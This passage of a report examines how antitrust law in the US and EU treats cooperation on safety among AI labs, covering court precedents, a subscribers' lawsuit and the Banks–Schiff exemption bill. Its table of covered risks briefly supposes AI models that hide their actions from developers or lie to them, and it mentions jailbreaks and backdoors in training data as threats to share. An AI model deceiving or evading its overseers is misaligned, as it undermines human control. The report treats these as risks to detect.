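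If cooperation between labs breaks competition law, private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and each company in the agreement can be liable for the whole sum. For example, if an illegal slowdown cost customers $100 million, a court could award them $300 million, and a single lab might have to pay all of it. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can also sue, and the Justice Department can prosecute the worst cases as crimes.

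### Why safety is not a general defence

In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price. A client had to choose an engineer before the two could discuss fees. When the government sued, the Society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to design unsafe structures. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

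The trial court had not examined whether competitive bidding made structures more dangerous, and the Supreme Court agreed that it didn't have to, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. IR Global's *Classic Antitrust Cases* quotes the passage in which the justices assumed that competition would improve every part of a bargain, including "quality, service, safety".

This is awkward for the labs because the engineers' argument closely resembles the argument about racing. Both arguments are that rivals under pressure will skimp on safety, so they should agree to compete less. A lab that relied on this argument in court could lose even if competition was in fact making labs skimp on safety.

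The ruling still lets courts consider arguments that cooperation improves competition. The Court accepted that ethical rules can sometimes promote competition, and told the Society that it could seek permission for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Labs could similarly argue that a common test helps customers tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and so rewards companies that take more care.

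Lawyers disagree about how much further a court could go. One antitrust expert quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the 1978 ruling arguably stops courts from weighing lost competition against any benefit unrelated to competition. Another warns that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers' own *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) notes that in a 2021 case about college athletes, the Supreme Court relied on the ruling again and concluded that anyone who wants an exception should ask Congress for one.

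Companies may lobby for legislation together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt truckers, even though they wanted to weaken a competitor. Frontier labs can therefore draft and lobby for a bill together, including one that would slow them all down.

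The protection covers joint lobbying, but not every tactic companies might use to influence the government. In 1983, lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott, even though its purpose was to obtain legislation. By the same reasoning, labs could jointly ask Congress for a mandatory pause, but agreeing to pause until Congress acted would be a serious legal risk.

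Informal approval from officials offers little protection either. Oil companies accused of propping up prices in the 1930s said that federal officials had known about their programme, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials who "winked at" such a scheme could not make it legal. The White House Accord shows that the president wants the six signatories to meet and develop standards, but it doesn't exempt what they agree there from competition law.

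### Five cases, from the safest to the riskiest

**Sharing a vulnerability.** If Anthropic found a jailbreak that made several companies' models write working malware and told OpenAI and Google, a court would ask what kind of information it had shared and whether that information could help the companies coordinate their business decisions. The jailbreak contains no information about prices or customers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and they have not withdrawn that statement.

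However, the 2014 statement doesn't fit some AI risks well. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, told the agencies that the statement deals with technical details such as threat signatures and IP addresses and doesn't adequately cover jailbreaks or poisoned training data. Information about a flaw in an unreleased model is even more sensitive, because it could reveal what the model can do and how close it is to launch.

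Anthropic could lower the risk by sharing only the prompt and its effect, and requiring recipients to use them only for security, as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement does. It should also be careful about whom it leaves out. The institute cites antitrust experts who see a Section 1 risk in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected large companies early access to its Mythos model for defensive security work. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, Omeed Assefi, said his staff monitored information sharing among AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

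Three labs might agree to measure their models' virology skills with the same test and publish the scores. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and ask who controlled the test and whether each lab could still run other tests, publish better results and decide for itself what to do about a bad score.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable for a letter that one company used against a competitor, even though the society had gained nothing. An employee of the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped draft the letter, which implied that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen used it to discourage buyers. A standards body for AI could reduce this risk by publishing its methods, letting outsiders comment on them, and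 keeping lab employees out of decisions about their rivals' models.

**Agreeing on a release threshold.** The labs could go further and agree not to release any model that scores too high on dangerous skills unless it has extra safeguards. A court would have to decide whether this was a product standard, like an electrical code, or a limit on output. The answer would depend largely on how soon a lab could build the required safeguards.

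The choice of threshold could also shut out a competitor. Suppose the three labs' models score 55 and an open-weight rival's model scores 65, where a higher score means more danger. A threshold of 60 would block only the rival. The labs would need evidence that the danger starts near 60.

They could not avoid the question by calling their votes lobbying. In the 1980s makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its code, and won by 394 votes to 390. State governments routinely adopted the code, but the Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel makers did not have the protection the railroads had enjoyed. SAFA, the planned standards body, would also be a private association. Its founders would be legally safer if an independent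 board set the threshold, published its reasons and let each lab decide whether to follow the threshold.

**Refusing to deal with a lab that fails.** Suppose Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all rent out computing power, agree not to supply any developer whose model fails the test. A court would ask whether the excluded developer could get enough computing power elsewhere. If it couldn't, the agreement might be illegal per se as a group boycott.

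The closest precedent is *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A gas industry association refused its seal of approval to a new kind of burner, and utilities then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The manufacturer said the tests weren't objective and its competitors had influenced them, and the Supreme Court let its case proceed. In 1985 the Court limited the rule that boycotts are automatically illegal mainly to those by companies with market power or control of something competitors need, which describes the largest cloud providers fairly well.

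The standards body could avoid most of this danger by publishing the test result and leaving each supplier, insurer and customer to decide for itself. A developer that fails the test should also have a right of appeal. But those precautions weaken the sanction, since a developer rejected by one supplier could go to another. FINRA can expel brokers without the same danger because Congress gave it that role and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A private AI body would also need a law to get comparable power.

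**Agreeing to delay training.** Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic agree that neither will start training its next model for six months. Unless the delay served some joint project, a court could treat it as a naked restriction on output and condemn it per se. The labs' best reply would be that judges have little experience with such agreements, which is one reason the Supreme Court has sometimes applied the rule of reason instead. Even under that rule, the labs would have to explain how the delay helped competition, and the engineers' case suggests they couldn't simply say competition was making AI dangerous.

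The legal risk depends heavily on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead compares the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023:

| How the labs pause | Antitrust risk in the US |
|---|---|
| **Each lab decides alone, under public pressure** | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **The labs sign a contract with each other** | High, because it looks like a joint restriction on output |
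| **Each lab signs with the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause if one model fails** | Uncertain; objective tests and an independent auditor would help |
| **A law requires the pause** | None for obeying it |

Labs can lower the legal risk mainly by acting alone or by getting the government to require the delay. The shared auditor is another option, but a court could still find that the labs had agreed with one another if each signed only because it knew the others had signed the same terms.

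Customers might find it hard to prove that a delay had cost them money. Michigan accused oil companies of conspiring since 1979 to hold back renewable energy, partly by abandoning their own projects. A federal court dismissed the case because most of the alleged harms were too indirect, and it rejected the state's claims about lost variety and innovation, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026). The chatbot subscribers who have sued over the supposed AI slowdown could meet a similar objection. But a delay of a few months would be much easier to trace than a conspiracy that supposedly lasted over four decades, and the Justice Department doesn't have to show that it lost money.

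### How cooperation can make products less safe

Two cases about cars show why governments don't exempt every agreement that concerns safety or health from competition law. In January 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduced smog. The companies had presented their joint work as a way to develop the equipment faster. But they shared patents without charging royalties, which removed much of the reward for inventing something better.

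The government alleged that the carmakers had agreed to announce and install pollution-control equipment only on common dates. It said they told California in 1964 that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. They fitted them to the 1966 models after the state approved devices from independent manufacturers. The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting guilt, so no court ruled on the evidence. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay the equipment and required them to license patents to others.

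In July 2021, the European Commission fined the Volkswagen group and BMW €875 million for forming a cartel with Daimler on diesel exhaust cleaning. The companies had held technical meetings between 2009 and 2014 about AdBlue, a liquid used to remove nitrogen oxides from exhaust. Using more AdBlue removes more of these gases but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and refill intervals, and assured one another that they would not clean beyond the legal minimum, though better technology was available. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

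The Commission did not object to the carmakers agreeing on a standard filler neck and common quality requirements for AdBlue. Those agreements made the technology easier to use, whereas the other agreement removed any reason for a carmaker to outperform its competitors.

AI labs could make the same mistake with a joint standard. For example, three labs might agree to test new models for two weeks before release. This would set only a minimum if each lab could still test for longer and tell customers that it had. But if the labs also agreed not to test for longer or advertise stronger safeguards, two weeks would become the maximum too. Labs that found it expensive to compete on safety would have a commercial reason to want the second agreement, and outsiders might see only the first.

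The Commission applied Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies must judge for themselves whether they meet all four conditions, and they risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they are wrong. A separate regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements, but not those that limit the partners' output. European law therefore gives labs a clearer basis than American law for arguing that a safety agreement brings technical progress. They would still have to show why each of them couldn't achieve the same safety alone, and a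 pause by all the leading labs might not leave substantial competition in place.

### The protections that already exist in the US

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) dates from 1984 and now covers joint research, production and the writing of standards. It requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government within 90 days, anyone who wins a lawsuit against them over the notified work can recover only the actual loss. In the earlier example, the labs would owe $100 million instead of $300 million.

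The NCRPA covers the joint design of safety tests well, and Felstead thinks it would also cover an exchange of technical benchmarks. But it protects only partners who make or carry out a contract, so an informal exchange between researchers might not qualify. It also excludes agreements that restrict how the partners market or supply their products, so it doesn't cover most release thresholds and pauses.

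A body like SAFA could seek protection as a standards development organisation, but only if its procedures were open, allowed appeals and balanced competing interests. The law protects the organisation but not the participating companies. SAFA could therefore escape triple damages for a faulty standard while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face them.

Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they start. The department may answer that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Even a favourable letter states only what the department currently intends, and it doesn't prevent customers from suing. Felstead suggests that labs may have avoided the procedure because a refusal to answer would leave them more uncertain than before. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer some requests within seven days. Without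 a similar promise for AI, a model could be obsolete before the labs learned whether they could test it together. The law firm Pillsbury cites the agencies' joint pandemic statement as an example of guidance for cooperation that serves public welfare.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers the strongest protection because it lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers certain research shared between labs. That argument would fit a prompt that lets hackers steal data through an AI agent, but it would be much harder to apply to a finding that a model lies to its developers, which may not threaten any computer network.

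This protection is also unreliable. The law lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it only through short extensions, including one that ran until 30 September 2026. A lab would need to check that Congress had renewed it again before relying on it. The antitrust agencies' 2014 statement doesn't depend on the law, but it protects labs less because it only describes how the agencies intend to act.

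### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

Until 2024, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration. One covered partners with no more than 20% of the market between them. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

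Neither zone would have helped the leading labs much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together almost certainly have more than 20% of any market for frontier models. They could have used the research zone only if three other developers were doing comparable work. If Meta or xAI had joined the project, fewer independent efforts would have remained. The rest of the guidelines would have been more useful, because it explained how the agencies decided whether a restriction was reasonably necessary to a joint project.

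The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, after the FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 in favour (Bloomberg Government, *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors*, 2024). The agencies said the document was out of date, ignored technologies such as AI, and risked creating safe harbours that the law didn't provide. They told companies to read the statutes and court decisions instead. That advice is reasonable for a routine joint venture, but it is less useful for an agreement to pause AI training, because no court has ruled on one.

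Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the withdrawal, later became the FTC's chairman. In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened an inquiry into replacement guidance. The FTC asked which topics and technologies the guidance should cover, and mentioned information sharing and algorithmic pricing but not AI safety. The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for a safe harbour for safety and security work. It endorsed a proposal to deny that protection to naked agreements on price or output, unjustified rules that shut out competitors, and exchanges of sensitive information that the project didn't need.

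The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In August, AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reported that comments had closed in May and that no replacement had appeared. Several of the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November. Assefi left the Antitrust Division at the end of June. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward has led it since, while the Senate considers a permanent head.

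A narrower update, extending the 2014 cybersecurity statement to AI threats, may come first. Woodward said in September that the administration was considering it, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern and said none had asked. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers the statement a useful model for sharing vulnerabilities, but not necessarily for agreements about release dates or the pace of development. Such guidance could persuade a judge but would not bind one, and private plaintiffs could still sue over an agreement that both agencies had decided not to challenge.

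## Why did an antitrust exemption for AI safety divide Washington?

Agency guidance can't stop customers from suing, so a lab needs an exemption from Congress if it wants legal certainty before discussing a slowdown with a rival. In September 2026, the heads of the two leading labs publicly disagreed about whether to wait for an exemption.

### What Amodei and Altman wanted

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that the government should mediate safety talks between labs "or at least enable" them. He said officials wouldn't have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but didn't need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation"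 before starting work.

The two men seem to have had different kinds of cooperation in mind, so they could both be right. Altman had just promised to admit independent evaluators, which OpenAI can do without an agreement with a competitor. Existing law also leaves space for joint tests. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks labs have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Amodei, however, also wanted labs to agree on limits to development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such a deal could look like an agreement to restrict output.

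Amodei used the word "waiver", but as Mondaq points out, an agency can't create a new exemption from a statute, so Congress would have to create one.

In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, not just talk to each other. The request gave sceptics a reason to doubt that a narrow waiver would stay narrow.

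### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now called SpaceXAI) and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription.

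The plaintiffs reportedly rely on public evidence. Altman, Musk and Hassabis each endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also claim the companies began talking months earlier, and cite the July statement in which lab employees described the pressure not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' similar argument that competition was too dangerous. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's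 *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't claim that AI is safe, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that it "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

The plaintiffs quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". But the July statement they rely on describes competitive pressure, which is a reason individual accountability may not be enough.

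The plaintiffs' biggest problem is proving an agreement. Musk and Hassabis committed xAI and Google to nothing in their replies, and Altman promised only to admit evaluators. He described pacing as a topic of recent discussions inside OpenAI, not with other labs. None of them named a model, a date or a length of delay. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests that the labs hadn't yet made a deal, since he was asking for permission to discuss one. Because the July statement asked the government to act, the companies can also argue that the law protects it as lobbying.

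Public endorsements can still support a case, because companies can reach an agreement through announcements if each makes clear that it will act when the others do. The July statement could help the plaintiffs, because a lab that can't risk slowing down alone probably expects others to join it when it slows down. Private messages between executives would be much stronger evidence than social media posts, and the plaintiffs could demand those messages if a judge let the case proceed. The FTC has also acted against companies that publicly invited a rival to raise prices, even when the rival didn't accept. But customers can't sue under the law it used, so the subscribers have to show that somebody accepted Amodei's invitation.

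The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. When they sued, none of the four companies had announced a delay under the alleged agreement. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra ten days later and Anthropic postponed a training run in November, but each gave its own safety reasons. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up is also evidence against a conspiracy to slow down.

Even a small loss per customer could lead to large damages. Suppose a six-month delay made a $20-a-month subscription worth 5% less. Each customer would lose $6, or $18 after a court tripled the damages, and ten million customers could recover $180 million. The 5% would be hard to prove, because the plaintiffs would need to show what the missing model could have done for them and that the company would have included it in the subscription at the same price.

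The court does not appear to have ruled on any of this by early December. Even if the suit fails, it may discourage cooperation, since the companies must pay to defend themselves and might have to hand over internal messages. The suit therefore strengthens the argument for an antitrust exemption, which the subscribers say they don't mind the labs requesting.

### What officials said about an exemption

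FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded three days after Amodei's essay. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington, meaning that the leading companies wanted to keep competitors out. He also doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both more safety rules and an exemption, as Koenig reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* (2026).

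Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable if the same few companies help write the rules and then meet privately to decide how fast everyone should develop AI. It is less reasonable if the exemption only lets labs warn one another about jailbreaks, because sharing those warnings would do little to keep competitors out.

Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work. Two Biden-era officials took a similar view. Jonathan Kanter, who once held Woodward's job, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said existing laws could already deal with dangerous or defective products.

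These officials were mostly answering an easier question than the one Amodei had raised. Kanter's reassurance covers shared tests and warnings, but the law may well prohibit an agreement to postpone training. He also argued that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products, but whether they do is the point in dispute if the labs are in the kind of race that the July signatories described.

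President Trump at first dismissed the debate. On 14 September he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The same day he said that the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, which suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

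Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord and praised it as morally binding. He was now willing to back joint safety commitments, but his view of regulation had changed much less, since the Accord lets companies police themselves. The agreement also gave them no antitrust exemption for the regular meetings he had encouraged them to hold.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants the government to have more control over the labs. His bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before deploying them. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objects that the bill could lead to nationalisation. The two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In June,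 Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* had counted Hawley among the Republican populists reluctant to give AI companies anything resembling a win, and an antitrust exemption would clearly be one.

### The Banks and Schiff proposal

Members of Congress had drafted an exemption well before Amodei asked for his waiver. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered a version in the House in June. On 13 July Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed a similar one as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Ten days later they introduced it separately as the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act.

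Supporters presented the exemption mainly as a defence against China. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) argued that developers are the first to notice attempts to copy their models, but legal uncertainty discourages them from responding together.

The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), covers much more than copying. The table below summarises its six kinds of risk and gives an example of each.

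| Risk the amendment covers | Something labs might discuss |
|---|---|
| **Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons** | A jailbreak that produces instructions for growing a virus |
| **Disruption of critical infrastructure** | A model that can shut down part of a power grid |
| **Loss of people's ability to monitor or stop an AI system** | A model that hides its actions from its developer |
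| **Self-improvement that could lead to any of these** | Signs that a model can train a stronger successor by itself |
| **Theft or dangerous use by a hostile state** | An attempt to steal a model's weights |
| **Vulnerability to unauthorised access** | A distillation campaign, or a backdoor hidden in training data |

The third risk matters most for alignment. The 2015 cybersecurity law doesn't clearly cover a finding that a model lies to its developers, but this proposal would, because it refers to deceptive and evasive activity by the AI.

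Labs could exchange information, software, data and staff to deal with these risks. They would have to act in good faith, and only an insubstantial part of what they exchanged could serve another purpose. A lab that received information would need internal controls on its use. The exemption would probably apply if Anthropic sent OpenAI a jailbreak so that both could fix it, but it would not apply if the message also revealed the price of Anthropic's next model, because the amendment rules out exchanges of price information.

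The exemption is an affirmative defence, so customers could still sue. The labs would then have to prove that they qualified by showing that they had, more likely than not, acted in good faith and for the purpose of safety. This would protect against abuse, but it would reassure a cautious lab less than immunity from suit would.

The amendment would also let labs coordinate on delaying or limiting the training, testing or release of AI, after sending the Attorney General written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction. Senator Jim Banks' office called the exemption "narrowly tailored" in its press release, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), but didn't list this provision among the key ones. The separate bill also covers coordinated delays, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*.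 Two months before Amodei's essay, a bill promoted as protection from Chinese spies already contained much of the legal cover he would need.

This part of the amendment has weak public safeguards. The labs would have to give notice but would not need approval, and the text sets no waiting period or time limit. The government would have to keep the notice secret, so the public might never learn that the labs had agreed to a pause, or why. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the arrangement. Under Latta's version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the FTC would also receive the notice and could go to court.

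The labs might not find the exemption reliable either. Its wording protects an exchange of information to coordinate a delay, but a customer's lawyer could argue that it doesn't protect the delay itself. The exemption also wouldn't apply if the Attorney General determined that the labs were acting in bad faith, so their protection would depend partly on who held that office.

The separate bill nonetheless attracted unusually varied support. Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed it. Gail Slater, who ran the Antitrust Division in 2025, did too. She acknowledged that rivals who share information can harm competition but thought the bill's drafting minimised that danger. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argued instead that companies free to coordinate on threats "lose the excuse for staying silent".

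The proposal's fate in the defence bill was still unclear in early December. The Senate had ordered the July amendment "to lie on the table", which is the usual treatment of an amendment that senators have submitted but not yet taken up, not a rejection. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but further negotiations followed. The separate bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)*. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a continuing push to add stricter chip export controls to the year-end defence bill. Neither version of the exemption appears to have become law by then.

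### What antitrust experts advised

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber says the panel includes economists, academics and former senior enforcers from seven administrations. Most who replied opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help.

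The Chamber printed seven anonymous answers and didn't say how many experts had replied or how many held each view. Six of the seven rejected an exemption, and four of those six favoured guidance instead. The seventh thought explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance, because otherwise "we risk a slippery slope". Since the Chamber chose which answers to print, these numbers don't measure opinion among antitrust experts generally.

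One expert feared that Congress would write rules that new technology soon made obsolete, or would give in to short-term politics, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. Another wanted the Justice Department to answer requests for business review letters promptly. A third liked the idea of such letters but wished for more confidence in today's agencies. One of the two who didn't mention guidance preferred binding regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

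Guidance would help a lab that mainly fears the government, but it would not have stopped the four subscribers. One expert who opposed an exemption conceded that fear of legal risk could discourage useful cooperation. The Chamber had asked experts only about slowing or coordinating releases, so those who rejected an exemption for that might still accept the information-sharing half of the Banks and Schiff proposal.

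### The motives behind the resistance

**Fear of collusion** is the best reason to oppose an exemption for slowdowns. The carmakers accused of delaying smog controls had also presented their cooperation as a public benefit, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a pause was necessary or just suited the labs. But this fear is a poor reason to stop a lab from telling others about a jailbreak. Congress could address much of the objection by protecting threat-sharing first and requiring a public explanation and an end date for any joint delay.

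PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports a separate concern among some smaller companies, legislators and regulators that a waiver might strengthen the industry's largest players. The July amendment would let any two or more private organisations cooperate, so a start-up could qualify. But it wouldn't require OpenAI or Google to include one, and a start-up that learned of a serious vulnerability months after its rivals would be at a disadvantage. An exemption could require participants to share urgent warnings with any developer able to keep them secure.

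Concern about competition with China can lead people to support or oppose cooperation between labs. Banks wants American labs to work together so that they stay ahead. But the same concern makes a joint slowdown unattractive, since Chinese labs could use the time to catch up. China Daily, a state newspaper, complained that Amodei's plan resembled a club that wrote its rules before announcing the guest list.

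**Distrust of the companies** is the hardest objection to address by redrafting the exemption. Someone who thinks the labs are exaggerating the danger to gain an advantage will see even a tightly written exemption as a disguised favour. Ferguson and Trump questioned the companies' motives, and many Democrats are also wary of the companies. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate technology companies. Schiff will be in the Senate majority from January, but he will need votes from colleagues who have promised voters more oversight of the industry his bill would protect.

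## Do voluntary rules prepare the way for law or delay it?

Voluntary rules can prepare the way for law by letting AI labs find out what works before a legislature requires it of everyone. They can also delay law, because politicians who can point to a company's promise have less reason to pass anything. Both can happen at once, since a company may welcome a law that copies its own practice and fight one that goes further. The useful evidence is therefore what each law added to existing practice and how the companies reacted to the additions.

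### How the safety framework became California law

Safety frameworks are the clearest example of a company practice that became law. Anthropic had adopted one two years before California required it.

California's legislature first passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills relied less on liability and more on disclosure, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

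Newsom signed one of them, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. A developer that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and trains a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations must now publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company identifies catastrophic risks, what safeguards it uses and how it protects its model weights. *GUARDRAILS Act 2026 Explained* gives the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident as 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent.

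California's SB 53 lets companies largely decide what goes in their frameworks, and sets no level of danger at which they must stop. Anthropic could drop a promise to pause, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can now be penalized for breaking promises it didn't require. Calvin complains that Anthropic keeps a weaker framework for legal purposes alongside its main policy, which suggests that this may already be happening.

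Amodei has defended starting with disclosure. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. Disclosure would supply evidence for a more precise law later. He says Anthropic helped pass SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. His later call for binding rules fits the view that disclosure was only a first step.

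### The European code and the companies that refused it

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but doesn't specify how. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out a way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply, and have to show it in some other way.

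For its most capable models, a signatory must write a safety framework, give it to the Commission's AI Office, and send the office a report on each new model before selling it in the EU. It must also decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and not proceed with a model that exceeds that level. These requirements are closer than SB 53 to what companies promised at Seoul, because they keep the duty to stop. The company still writes the criteria, but a regulator can question them. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with $50 billion in sales, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

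OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, but Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. No major Chinese developer signed.

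xAI's objections had little to do with safety frameworks. Meta's refusal is more awkward for the idea of a trial run, because Meta had promised at Seoul to publish a framework and had done so. It accepted the practice when it answered only to itself, and declined a code that would have let a regulator examine the result.

### What the labs have lobbied for

A disclosure law requires little new work from a lab that already discloses, so a lab's support for one is weak evidence that it supports regulation more broadly. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This is the clearest case of a lab offering a voluntary commitment in place of a state law. SB 53 as signed did not let companies meet its requirements by signing the EU code.

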